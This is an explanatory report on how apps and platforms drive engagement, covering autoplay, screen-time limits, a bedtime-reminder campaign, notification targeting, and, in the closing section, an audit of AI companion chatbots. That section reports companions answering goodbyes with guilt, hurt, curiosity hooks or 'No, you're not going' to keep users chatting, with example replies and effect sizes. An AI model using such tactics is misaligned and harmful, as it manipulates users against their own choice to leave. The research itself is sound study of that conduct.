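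Participants had mixed opinions about turning autoplay off. Before the study, 95 percent felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, although 62 percent disliked content playing automatically. Afterwards, about half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, mostly for convenience; one didn't want to get out of bed to look for the remote. About a third planned to keep it off, including one who found that starting each episode by hand helped them notice how many they had watched. Schaffner and colleagues suggest letting viewers choose how many episodes can play before autoplay stops.

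The study leaves infinite scroll to future research, and its result may not apply there. People already swipe to reach each new video in a short-video feed, so the equivalent of turning off autoplay would be a stop after a certain number of videos. That might interrupt people more effectively than removing the autoplay countdown does, or they might learn to swipe past it.

### Limits that people set for themselves

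The best evidence on self-set limits comes from a large experiment that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran in the spring and summer of 2020 and reported in *Digital Addiction* (2021). They recruited US adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram ads. At the start, participants averaged 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Everyone installed an app that recorded their screen time, and a random 60 percent could also use it to set a daily limit for each app on their phone. Changes to a limit took effect the next day.

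Access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. This intention-to-treat effect, which counts everyone offered the limits whether or not they used them, weakened only slightly over time. 78 percent of participants set limits tight enough to restrict their use and kept using the limits into the final weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

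The low drop-out rate is less informative because the researchers held back most of the payment until the end and, before revealing who would get which treatment, asked people either to leave at once or to commit to finishing. A better sign is that only about 4 percent permanently opted out of the limits, which they could do without leaving the study.

The surveys also asked people how much they would ideally use each app and encouraged them to set limits to match. At the outset, 23 percent were moderately or very interested in limits, and 34 percent weren't interested at all. Yet 89 percent of those offered limits used them, according to Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's 2026 policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*. The economists contrast this with the limits built into most phones and platforms, which people rarely use, partly because they are buried in settings menus. They expect that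 offering the feature without the surveys' guidance would have had a smaller effect.

The 22-minute figure covers only certain apps on one phone, so it would overstate the time saved if someone reached their Instagram limit and switched to TikTok or a laptop. But people with limits reported fewer signs of compulsive use, such as losing sleep or staying on their phone longer than intended. Their overall well-being rose by 0.04 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant.

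In the same experiment, the researchers paid a group, chosen separately at random, $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these apps. During the three weeks of payments, use fell by 56 minutes a day. The group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than others did in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using an app less today therefore seems to make it easier to use it less later, and using it more presumably makes that harder.

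Allcott and colleagues use both results to estimate that people would spend 48 fewer minutes a day on these apps, or 31 percent less, if they had no problems with self-control. That is more than double the direct effect of the limits, because overuse on one day builds a habit that increases use on later days. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and on the assumption that the limits completely removed self-control problems, which they probably didn't.

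People also vary widely around the average. In the model, poor self-control accounts for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. A uniform cap would restrict many people who have little need of one, whereas a self-set limit lets each person choose how much help they want.

### How easy should a limit be to override?

A limit that nobody can override may lock people out when they have a good reason to continue, and they may then stop using the limit. A limit that people can dismiss with one tap may do little to reduce use. Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing both let people override a limit immediately.

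In the 2020 experiment, the researchers also randomly varied what happened when people reached their limit. Some could extend it at once, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and some couldn't extend it at all. The idea behind a delay is that temptation, unlike a real need, may fade during the wait.

Suppose that when someone reaches a limit, carrying on feels worth 10 points and stopping is worth 4, and that the appeal of carrying on halves every minute. If they can override the limit immediately, they will carry on. If they have to wait two minutes first, carrying on will feel worth only 2.5, so they will stop. Someone who has to answer an important message, worth a steady 8, will extend the limit with or without the wait. But if the appeal of carrying on halves only every ten minutes, it will still be 8.7 after two minutes, so the wait won't change the decision.

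The right delay therefore depends on how quickly urges fade. Allcott and colleagues should be able to estimate this from the random delays, but in June 2026 they described that analysis as forthcoming. The 22-minute figure averages over every version of the limit, so it doesn't show whether the easily overridden ones worked. One Sec, ScreenZen and Unpluq also use delays, adding a brief pause before an app opens. The pause could stop a session from starting, which a limit can do only after the person has used up the day's allowance.

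### Bedtime reminders that increased late-night use

The sleep-reminder campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang report that 28 celebrities recorded videos of less than 30 seconds each, telling viewers, as if speaking to a friend, that it was late and time to sleep.

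The platform randomly assigned a tenth of its users to a treatment group. When these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the software added a small bonus to the reminders' ranking scores, which made a reminder more likely to appear but didn't guarantee it. The bonus stopped for each user after one reminder appeared, so nobody received more than one boosted reminder.

The analysis covers 100,000 people from each group. At least one reminder appeared in the feeds of 18.5 percent of the treatment group and 2.3 percent of the control group, who could still get one through the ordinary ranking. The increases of 14.75 percent in late-night use and 2.18 percent in total use are intention-to-treat effects, which means they include everyone in the treatment group, though most of them never saw a reminder. Luo and colleagues also estimate the effect on people who saw a reminder because of the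 boost.

| Measure during the campaign | Average for everyone assigned | Estimate for people who saw a reminder because of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Late-night use (1–5 a.m.) | +14.75% | +92.85% |
| Total use | +2.18% | +13.51% |
| Time spent playing videos | +2.71% | +16.77% |
| Live-stream viewing | No clear change | No clear change |

Each estimate in the last column is the average effect divided by the extra share of people who saw a reminder (16.2 percentage points). For late-night use, 14.75 / 0.162 is about 91, close to the published figure, which uses a slightly different baseline. The platform's average user spends about 1.8 hours a day on the app. If the people in the experiment did too, total use rose by a little over 2 minutes a day on average, or by about 15 minutes for those who saw a reminder because of the boost.

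In a week-by-week analysis, late-night use was 13.8 percent higher than the control group's during the campaign, 6.9 percent higher the following week and still 3.6 percent higher eight weeks later. Total use was about 1 percent higher for six weeks, though several of those weekly estimates were not statistically significant by the usual threshold.

The increase seems to have come from people who were already using the app at night. Among those who hadn't used it between 1 and 5 a.m. in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2 percent lower in the treatment group. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the message may have worked as intended for some people.

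### How a reminder could retrain the feed

Luo and colleagues argue that people's reactions to the reminders taught the recommender system that it had been showing them too little celebrity content. In their model, the platform has an estimate of how much of this content a person wants. New data move that estimate part of the way towards the person's true taste:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × true taste

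The weight w is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the data are more informative. The model also assumes that the platform changes the feed only if the estimate moves by more than a threshold, because changing the feed has a downside.

Suppose celebrity videos make up 2 percent of someone's feed, the person would like 6 percent, and the threshold is 1 percentage point. In an ordinary week w is 0.1, so the estimate rises by only 0.4 points and the feed doesn't change. If the person's reaction to a reminder raises w to 0.5, the estimate rises by 2 points and the feed moves to 4 percent. The feed stays at 4 percent after the campaign ends, and the better match keeps the person watching, so a temporary campaign can start a feedback loop.

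Several results fit this explanation. The treatment group's feeds shifted towards categories such as games, anime and sport, which people who liked celebrity content had already tended to see. The shift continued in the eight weeks after the campaign. Live-stream viewing, which this recommender system doesn't control, didn't change.

People who got the reminders watched a larger share of what the app recommended in almost every category, and the increase wasn't clearly related to how close a category was to celebrity content. If the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrities, one would expect the increase to be mainly in celebrity videos and similar content. Luo and colleagues conclude that the app had become better at choosing individual videos within each category, though they can't rule out that the reminders made people fonder of the platform in general.

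### Could one video do this?

The rise in late-night use is unlikely to be due to chance, since in the weekly analysis it is 15 times its standard error. Its cause is far less certain. Luo and colleagues point out that the campaign changed at most one in 400 of a person's daily recommendations. Each person got no more than one boosted reminder, so the share over the eight days was closer to one in 3,200.

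The platform also already had plenty of evidence about how much users liked celebrity videos. The average user in the control group was shown about eight a day and played about three. Even the 20% of users who had been shown the least celebrity content were shown roughly three a day. In the example, w can rise from 0.1 to 0.5 only if the week's data become nine times as informative, and one extra video of a familiar kind seems unlikely to add that much information.

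The changes in people's feeds offer only modest support. During the campaign, celebrity videos rose from 2.03 to 2.06 percent of the average feed in the treatment group, while gaming videos rose from 3.92 to 4.07 percent. Most people never saw a reminder, which may explain why the rise in celebrity videos was small. But it is still odd that gaming videos rose more, when the reminders should have taught the platform about people's taste for celebrities. The model also predicts the largest change among people whose taste for celebrities the platform had only partly learned. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between the groups aren't statistically significant.

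Late-night viewing may have changed the feeds, rather than the other way round. The platform scores videos partly by time of day, so people who stay up later may see more of the videos it scores highly at night, possibly games and anime. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hours would help test this.

Habit could explain why the extra late-night use lasted. When Allcott and colleagues paid people to use their phones less, the reduction faded over several weeks, much as the extra late-night use did here. Luo and colleagues reject habit as the main explanation because it would repeat old viewing patterns rather than shift viewing among dozens of categories. But if late-night feeds contain a different mix of videos, habit could produce both the lasting use and the shift in categories. It still wouldn't explain why late-night use rose initially.

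One reminder could plausibly have this large an effect if it led to other actions. Someone might open the celebrity's page, watch five more videos and follow the account, which would give the recommender system much more data than a single view would. Records of what people did in the minutes after a reminder would show how often this happened.

The estimate that exposure nearly doubled late-night use also depends on the assumption that the reminder was the only difference between the groups. It could be badly wrong if being in the treatment group changed anything else about the app. The average increase of 14.75 percent doesn't depend on this assumption, so it is the safer figure. It may be slightly too low, because the recommender system learns from everyone's data and the campaign could also have influenced the control group's feeds.

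### Better recommendations or a defeated safeguard?

On a favourable reading, the campaign corrected the app's mistake about what people liked, and they chose to watch more because it offered them videos they liked better. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could deliberately use such campaigns to discover tastes their systems have missed.

The other reading is that the system learned from a safeguard how to get around it. The campaign was meant to reduce late-night use, and the platform publicly described it as a way to protect users' well-being. Instead, late-night use rose, and people may have lost sleep as a result. More viewing is consistent with both readings, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

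The experiment didn't measure sleep or satisfaction, so it can't show whether people were better off. It would have helped to ask them the next morning whether they were glad they had stayed up. Either way, the campaign failed at its stated aim, and better videos at 3 a.m. would have done little for someone who wanted help going to bed.

The 2022 campaign may have failed more because of how the platform delivered the reminders than because reminders don't work in general. Celebrities delivered them inside the ranked feed, and the recommender system apparently learned from how people responded. A plain full-screen message might have worked differently if responses to it were kept out of the training data. A platform could test this by randomly showing some people a plain message and others a celebrity reminder, and excluding the responses of half of each group from the training data. It could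 also let people choose what time they get the reminder, since nobody in the 2022 campaign had asked for one.

### What regulators and a jury have concluded

The European Commission wants to change the designs themselves. In 2026 it issued several sets of preliminary findings under the Digital Services Act. In such findings, the Commission explains how it thinks a company has broken the law, and the company can then respond. If the Commission confirms the findings in a final decision, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its annual worldwide turnover.

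| Date | Service | Main concern | Changes the Commission suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations | Disable features such as infinite scroll, add screen-time breaks and change the recommender system |
| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | Addictive design, including autoplay and infinite scroll | Turn both features off by default |
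| 6 November | TikTok's "For You" feed | "Rabbit holes" of similar, potentially harmful videos | Give more weight to explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time and make controls more accessible |

In its February findings on TikTok, the European Commission said a constant supply of new videos can put people into "autopilot mode". It also said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it, according to EUbusiness. The Commission considered TikTok's screen-time tools too weak because users can easily dismiss them, according to TechCentral.ie's *European Commission finds TikTok contravened Digital Services Act*. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic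 Risk*.

Meta's case concerns the same features. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, puts the maximum fine at around $12 billion, based on Meta's 2025 revenue.

In its November findings, the Commission judged that TikTok's "Not interested" button and similar measures did little to reduce how often the feed recommends harmful content (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). TikTok replied that the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users direct control over what they see. In the Northeastern University audit, the button did work, but renewed watching sometimes undid its effect.

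Ending TikTok's reliance on viewing time would be a large change, since watching was the strongest signal in the most recent audit. It might also weaken the loop that Luo and colleagues propose, because the platform they describe ranks videos partly by how long it expects people to watch. But the feed would have far less data to learn from.

In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) sees consequences for other very large platforms with similar feeds. The Commission also issued preliminary findings in July about TikTok's protection of minors. None of these cases appears to have reached a final decision by early December 2026, so neither company has yet had to change its design because of them.

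The experiments support some of these proposals better than others. The Netflix study gives limited support for turning autoplay off by default, but no comparable study has tested infinite scroll. The Commission's objection to limits that people can click away is plausible, and the random delays in the 2020 experiment could test it directly. The success of limits that people set for themselves doesn't show that compulsory screen-time breaks would work.

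In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. *K.G.M. v. Meta et al.* was the first of thousands of pending social media addiction suits to reach trial, according to Allcott and colleagues. TikTok settled before the trial. Negreiro and Anaç consider the damages insignificant for companies of this size but think the verdict could influence the companies' product design. The verdict doesn't bind the courts hearing other cases, and it isn't evidence of how much any one feature increases use across the population. In June, Allcott and colleagues still described the legal position as unsettled.

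Regulators and courts also lack an agreed test for addictive design. *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, from Tech Policy Press, says the term has no precise definition and argues that the problem lies in how a service combines its features, data and algorithms. If so, removing one feature may achieve less than critics of that feature hope. The Joint Research Centre's review, published on 11 November, covers what is known about how well different policy measures work, including gaps in the evidence and points of debate.

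Allcott and colleagues propose a test for separating addictive features from merely enjoyable ones. A feature is addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it when it is there. By that standard, Netflix's autoplay is addictive for some people and convenient for others. Among people who tried going without it, about a third wanted to keep it off and about half wanted it back. A platform could apply the test by asking people, when they aren't watching anything, whether they want autoplay on, and following their answer.

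## What do notification systems do when a person stops responding?

Some notification systems prioritise people who are drifting away from an app, because notifications affect their behaviour more than that of daily users. Others stop sending notifications after a week or a month without a response. Both approaches can reduce the total number of notifications, but only the second stops notifying people who no longer respond.

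A push notification appears on a phone even when the person isn't using the app that sent it. Unlike a feed, which has to show something once someone opens it, a notification system can send nothing.

### How an app chooses whether to send

Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*, last updated in March 2025, describes how Facebook handles notifications. An event, such as a friend's comment or a new recommendation, produces a possible notification. The software discards it if the person's settings exclude it. Otherwise, the software may score it to decide whether to show it inside Facebook, then score it again to decide whether to push it to the person's phone.

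The scores use predictions of how likely the person is to click the notification, to open Facebook after receiving it, to want it, and to turn off push notifications because of it. The signals include how many notifications of that type the person has clicked, when they last viewed their notifications, and when they were last active on Facebook. Meta doesn't say whether a long absence makes a push more or less likely. Someone who has been away for a month may be less likely to click, but Meta has more to gain from bringing them back.

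O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Should I send this notification?* that a system designed only to get the next click would send every notification, because people might open even a dull one but can't open one they never receive. Twitter, where they worked, therefore capped how many push notifications a person could get in a day, with a different cap for each of six types of user. One version of the system also held back any notification whose predicted chance of being opened was below a threshold.

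Neither rule accounts for how ignoring one notification affects a person's chance of opening the next. Suppose someone has a 2 percent chance of opening today's notification and a 10 percent chance of opening tomorrow's, but ignoring today's would cut tomorrow's chance to 7 percent. Sending both would produce about 9 opens per 100 people, while sending only tomorrow's would produce 10. O'Brien and colleagues estimated these effects from sequences of opened and ignored notifications in Twitter's records, and built a system that weighs future opens against the present one. In a live test, it sent fewer notifications than Twitter's existing system, people opened a larger share of them, and use of the platform stayed the same.

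A system like this has an incentive to send fewer notifications before an annoyed user switches them off. But the incentive is to get more opens later, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that opening a notification doesn't prove that someone benefited from it.

### Who will open the app, and who needs a push?

None of the predictions listed on Meta's Facebook page is about what the person would do without the notification. Leaving this out makes a large difference to who gets one, as an example with three invented people shows.

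| Person | Opens the app if notified | Opens it if not notified | Difference | Difference divided by chance if not notified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 88% | 20 in 1,000 | 0.02 |
| B | 30% | 10% | 200 in 1,000 | 2 |
| C | 3% | 1% | 20 in 1,000 | 2 |

If the system notifies the person most likely to open the app, it will send the message to A, who would almost certainly have opened the app anyway. It would notify B if its rule were instead based on how much the message raises each person's chance of opening the app.

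Now suppose an app has 100 users like A and 100 like B. If it notifies all the As and none of the Bs, 90 As and 10 Bs open it on average. If it notifies ten Bs and no As, 88 As and 12 Bs open it. The total is 100 people either way, so the second rule sends 90 percent fewer messages without any loss of use. But every message now goes to someone who would probably have stayed away, so the company can report a large cut in notifications while putting more pressure on the people who are leaving.

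LinkedIn has used a rule that gives even more weight to people who rarely visit. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) describes how LinkedIn divided the difference by the person's chance of visiting without a notification, and sent the notification if the result exceeded a threshold. It applied this rule to messages that can wait, such as news of a colleague's work anniversary. In the table, the division gives C the same score as B, although a message to B causes ten times as many visits. It also makes the rule sensitive to small errors, since C's score would halve if the true chance of an unprompted visit were 1.5 percent instead of 1 percent.

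Yuan and colleagues wanted to replace the hand-set threshold with a system that learns from sequences of notifications. In the paper, the system's reward is the number of visits over time. They mention that LinkedIn could also subtract from the reward when people disable notifications, which would reduce the reward for continuing to message someone who objects.

A rule that sends notifications based on how much they raise the chance of someone opening the app targets people who are unlikely to return on their own but whom a message can still sway. If a person had a 1 percent chance of opening the app with or without a message, the app would have no reason to send one. Some of the people targeted may be glad of a reminder, while others may have been trying to use the app less. The rule treats them alike because it uses only the chances of opening with and without a message.

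In 2022, Meta described a similar change to Instagram's notifications for a daily digest of friends' stories. The earlier model predicted clicks, and many of the digests went to active users who would have seen the stories anyway. To measure the digest's effect, Instagram randomly withheld half of the eligible notifications. It then trained a model to predict how much a notification would raise each person's chance of being active, and sent only the notifications with the highest predicted effect.

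Meta reports that Instagram sent substantially fewer digests with no decline in engagement. Active users benefited from fewer needless interruptions. Meta doesn't report whether less active users got more or fewer digests, so the result isn't evidence that Instagram contacted people less as they lost interest.

Other companies openly treat notifications as a way to bring people back. *UniPinRec*, a 2026 paper about a new recommender system at Pinterest, calls them an important way to reactivate users. It reports that when the new system chose the notifications' content, opens rose by 0.91 percent across all users and by 1.72 percent among dormant ones, and weekly active users rose by 0.09 percent. Kuaishou judged its new notification system partly by how many people used the app each day, which rose by 0.181 percent, while time in the app rose by 0.148 percent (*HGenPush*, 2026). These small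 gains come from comparing one notification system with another, so they don't show how much use notifications cause altogether.

Caps on notifications protect people only if they apply to each person, as Twitter's daily limit did. *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* (2022), another LinkedIn paper, describes a method for getting the most visits from notifications while keeping the total across all users below a ceiling. Some people can still get more messages than before under that kind of ceiling.

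### Fewer notifications and more use on Facebook

*Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post, quotes Meta's data scientists describing an experiment in which Facebook sent some people only a few notifications. These people visited Facebook less at first. The team suspected that greater satisfaction would eventually raise use, so they kept the experiment running for a year. The drop gradually disappeared, and by the end these people were using Facebook more than they would have with the usual notifications.

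The data scientists' explanation is that fewer disruptions led people to open Facebook more often without a prompt. They also recommend sending only the most relevant notifications, such as those a model expects people to rate five out of five in a survey. If the experiment both sent fewer notifications and chose more relevant ones, its result can't separate the effects of the two changes.

A company that ended such a test early would have concluded that fewer notifications reduce use. The result is a good argument for longer experiments, including at companies that care only about engagement. But Meta is reporting on itself, and it has an interest in showing that less intrusive notifications are good for business. Some people also want fewer notifications so that they spend less time on Facebook, and for them the change would have worked only temporarily.

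Instagram has since tried to make its notifications less repetitive. Meta explained in 2025 that models trained on engagement can favour the people and types of content someone has responded to before. If a person often reacts to one friend's posts, most of their notifications may be about that friend, even though they also interact with others. The same reinforcement can narrow a feed, and Meta says it can make people more likely to switch notifications off.

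The new framework multiplies each notification's predicted value by a penalty for resembling recent ones:

score = predicted value × (1 − w₁p₁) × (1 − w₂p₂) × …

Each p is 1 if the notification is too similar to a recent one in some respect, such as its author or type, and 0 if it isn't. The weights w set the size of the penalties. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for the author and 0.3 for the type. A notification about a close friend's story has a predicted value of 0.6, but the last notification was also about a story by that friend, so its score is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.3), or 0.21. A notification about another friend's reel, with a predicted value of 0.3 and no penalty, ranks higher. If the app requires a score of at least 0.4, it sends neither.

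Meta says the framework significantly reduced the daily number of notifications and increased the share that people clicked. The higher click rate is weak evidence that people liked the notifications better. If five notifications each have a 10 percent chance of a click and five others each have a 2 percent chance, the average is 6 percent. Dropping the second five raises the average to 10 percent, even though total clicks fall. Meta also plans to increase the penalties when someone has received many notifications in a short time, which would help people who feel overwhelmed more than variety alone would.

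### Duolingo's last reminder

The language-learning app Duolingo stops sending reminders after seven days of inactivity. In the talk *How to make learning as addictive as social media* (2023), its co-founder Luis von Ahn said the company decided to tell people this in one more message: "These reminders don't seem to be working. We'll stop sending them for now." According to von Ahn, people come back after this message because they feel that the app's owl mascot has given up on them.

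The message is both a courtesy and a last attempt to win the person back. It is true, and it tells people who relied on the reminders why they no longer get them. But von Ahn calls it passive-aggressive and presents it as a good way to get people to return. A plainer message with one button to keep the reminders and another to stop them would give the same information and make people feel less guilty.

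Von Ahn offers no figures or comparison group for the claim that people come back. Some learners would presumably have returned after a week anyway. Duolingo could find out how many by randomly assigning lapsed learners to get the current message, a neutral one or none. It could then check how many are still practising a month later, and ask them whether they were glad of the message.

Duolingo's published algorithm, by Yancey and Settles, chooses which reminder to send, not whether to send one. It learned from about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days and is designed to pick the wording most likely to lead to a completed lesson (Duolingo, 2020). Learners with long streaks of daily practice will often do a lesson whatever the wording, which would make any reminder written for them look more effective than it is. The algorithm therefore compares each reminder only with others sent to the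 same kind of learner.

Most algorithms of this type find the best option and keep using it, but Duolingo found in its data that reminders lose their appeal when repeated. So the company lowers the score of a recently used message and lets it recover over time, following the same forgetting curve it uses for vocabulary. Duolingo says that within weeks of the launch, more learners were completing lessons more often, and that the reminders were especially good at bringing new learners back.

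Reminders are easier to defend on Duolingo than on Instagram, because people usually install Duolingo to study. Von Ahn makes this argument and adds that learners want the reminders. But Duolingo sends its last reminder to people who have ignored a week of them, which is some evidence that those people no longer want them.

### Services that go quiet

In April 2026, YouTube made permanent a rule that stops a channel's push notifications to inactive subscribers, even those who asked for all of them. According to PPC Land's *YouTube stops push notifications for inactive subscribers in new rollout* (2026), the rule applies when a person has watched nothing from the channel for about a month and has received at least one recent notification from it without responding to any. The notifications still go to an inbox inside the app, and the pushes resume if the person watches anything from the channel.

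YouTube's rule includes no final appeal to the user, but it partly serves the company's own interest. YouTube says it worries that people who feel overwhelmed will turn off notifications for the whole app, which would cut off every channel. Social Media Today reports that fewer people in YouTube's test turned off notifications, both for single channels and entirely, though these results also come from the company. The rule applies to one channel at a time, so a person who has lost interest in YouTube as a whole could keep getting notifications from channels that don't yet meet the conditions.

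The rule also lets behaviour override a deliberate setting. A subscriber who chose "All" may want lock-screen alerts about new videos but save the videos for the holidays. YouTube would count this person as inactive after a month. It could respect the setting by asking before it stops the notifications, although the question would be another notification.

Google's Chrome browser similarly withdraws a website's permission to send notifications if the site sends many and the person rarely responds, but it tells people about the change. Agarwal says in *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* that people interact with fewer than 1 percent of notifications. Users can restore a site's permission or turn the feature off. In tests, the number of notifications fell significantly while total clicks hardly changed.

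Chrome's rule comes closer to serving only the user, since it isn't designed to bring anyone back to the site. Buonomo, Li and Davawala reported in *The multi-layered defenses that harden Chrome against abusive notifications* (August 2026) that Chrome had cut notifications on Android by more than 7 billion a day that year. That figure also includes the effects of measures against scams and limits on how fast disruptive sites can send messages, so it doesn't show the effect of the rule alone.

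### Trials of batching and silence

Outside researchers have tested the effects of changing how people get notifications from all their apps. For *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues recruited smartphone owners in India in 2017 and randomly assigned them to one of four notification schedules for two weeks. Some got notifications as usual, some in hourly batches, some at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m., and some not at all. Everyone could still open their apps to check for messages.

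| Outcome, compared with usual notifications | Three batches a day | None |
|---|---|---|
| Phone unlocks (average with usual notifications: 57) | 37 | 46 (not significant) |
| Inattention | Lower | No clear change |
| Stress | Lower | No clear change |
| Anxiety | No clear change | Higher |
| Feeling of missing important notifications | Higher | Higher |

Hourly batches of notifications made little difference, apart from making people feel less interrupted. The benefits of three batches a day were mostly around half a standard deviation, which is large for such a simple change. No schedule clearly changed how much people felt they overused their phones. The researchers tested more than two dozen outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so some of the differences could be due to chance. They also analysed only the 237 people who completed at least three-quarters of the surveys,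 leaving out 108 others.

Turning notifications off may not reduce phone use. In *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), a randomised trial with 205 people, a week without notifications had no detectable effect on screen time or on how often people checked their phones. People felt that their checking was less habitual, but they were more afraid of missing out. A simple comparison of 205 people split into two equal groups would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller one.

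Both trials found that people without notifications worried more about what they were missing. Fitz and colleagues suspect that participants in their trial were anxious partly because they couldn't change the setting. Delivering notifications at three predictable times a day seems to avoid much of that problem, and phones could offer this as an adjustable option.

A notification can also bring someone back without helping them do what they came for, so a company that counts only returns to its app can record a success even when the person hasn't benefited. *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, a trial of an app for people with high blood pressure, found that tailored notifications increased use of the app but did not increase short-term physical activity or reduce salt intake. The researchers suggest that greater use may have contributed to longer-term benefits.

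## What do chatbots do when a person wants to leave?

On five popular AI companion apps, 37 percent of replies to a goodbye used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to keep the conversation going. None of the 200 replies from a sixth app did this. AI companions are chatbots that offer friendship, romance or emotional support. Unlike someone closing a feed, a person leaving a chat may say so first, which gives the software a chance to respond.

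### How companion apps reply to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that nearly a quarter of real users on three companion apps said goodbye before leaving. Users were more likely to do so after a longer conversation.

In the paper's main audit, the language model GPT-4o simulated the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with each companion, and then the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". The apps and their replies were real, but the 1,200 "real farewells" described in the abstract did not come from real users.

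The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six apps, and two people judged whether each reply was manipulative. The share was 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.ai and 13.5 percent on Chai. Flourish, an app designed for mental wellness, had no manipulative replies. The overall share was 37 percent without Flourish and 31 percent with it.

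These replies came after only a few messages, so they don't depend on a long relationship, but the rates could differ for people who have used an app for months. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked from the popular characters shown on screen, so the results partly reflect which characters those apps were promoting.

The table shows the six tactics in the audit. Some replies used more than one. The last two columns come from separate experiments, which tested one message for each of five tactics.

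| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies | Example | Messages people sent after the goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 48 |
| Expressing hurt at being left | 21% | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.9 | 70 |
| Pressing for an answer | 20% | "You're just going to leave?" | 1.5 | 60 |
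| Hinting at something the user will miss | 16% | "I want to say one more thing" | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describing physical restraint | 13% | "No, you're not going" | 1.6 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Carrying on with the previous subject | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neutral reply, for comparison | – | "Goodbye and take care" | 0.2 | 46 |

### What people did after the reply

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built on GPT-4 and then send it one of three goodbyes. The chatbot gave a randomly assigned reply, and participants could either end the conversation or continue for up to ten minutes.

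Every tactic made people stay longer, send more messages and write more words. The hint at something more to say had the largest effect. It raised the average number of messages from 0.23 to 3.60, which the paper describes as an increase of up to 14 times. The multiple is large because hardly anyone wrote again after a neutral reply. The hint led people to send just over three extra messages and stay 82 seconds longer.

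The researchers told participants when to say goodbye, so the participants hadn't decided to leave on their own. The experiment shows that the chatbot's reply affects what people do next, but not how long it would delay someone who had their own reason to leave.

Many of the extra messages were repeated attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 50 for each tactic. In about three-quarters of them, the person said again that they were leaving, so a company that counted these messages as engagement would be including repeated goodbyes. About 43 percent of people responded politely, and some reassured the chatbot as they left.

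### Curiosity and anger instead of enjoyment

The hint worked mainly by making people curious. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, it raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale. People expected to enjoy continuing about equally whichever reply they got, with scores between 56 and 58 points. The effect was about the same after five minutes of chat as after 15.

Anger also seems to have contributed. People who felt angrier sent more messages and wrote more words but didn't stay longer, which is consistent with sending a quick retort. This evidence is weaker, because people rated their feelings after the conversation and the analysis can't prove that anger made them write. Guilt explained none of the effect, but people may have little reason to feel guilty about leaving a chatbot they first used 15 minutes earlier. The researchers also didn't ask whether people were glad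 they had stayed.

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. Clinging or controlling replies raised that intention by 24 to 28 points. The hint, which had kept people talking longest, didn't detectably raise it. A company could therefore use the most effective tactic without an obvious penalty.

That result may be too favourable to the hint. The neutral reply in this experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", so a warmer goodbye might have made the hint look worse. Participants were also imagining an app they had never used. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people aren't very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. But participants rated the hint as more manipulative than the neutral reply, even though it didn't make them want to quit.

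Noticing the tactic may offer some protection. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a notice for a webinar on the research, reports that curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they sense an intent to manipulate them. One person interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of chatbots and mental health, said that learning about manipulative goodbyes had begun to push them away from companion apps.

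### Leaving a longer relationship

The experiments tested single conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot, but many people have much closer ties to a companion chatbot. In an earlier study by De Freitas, about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their chatbot, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

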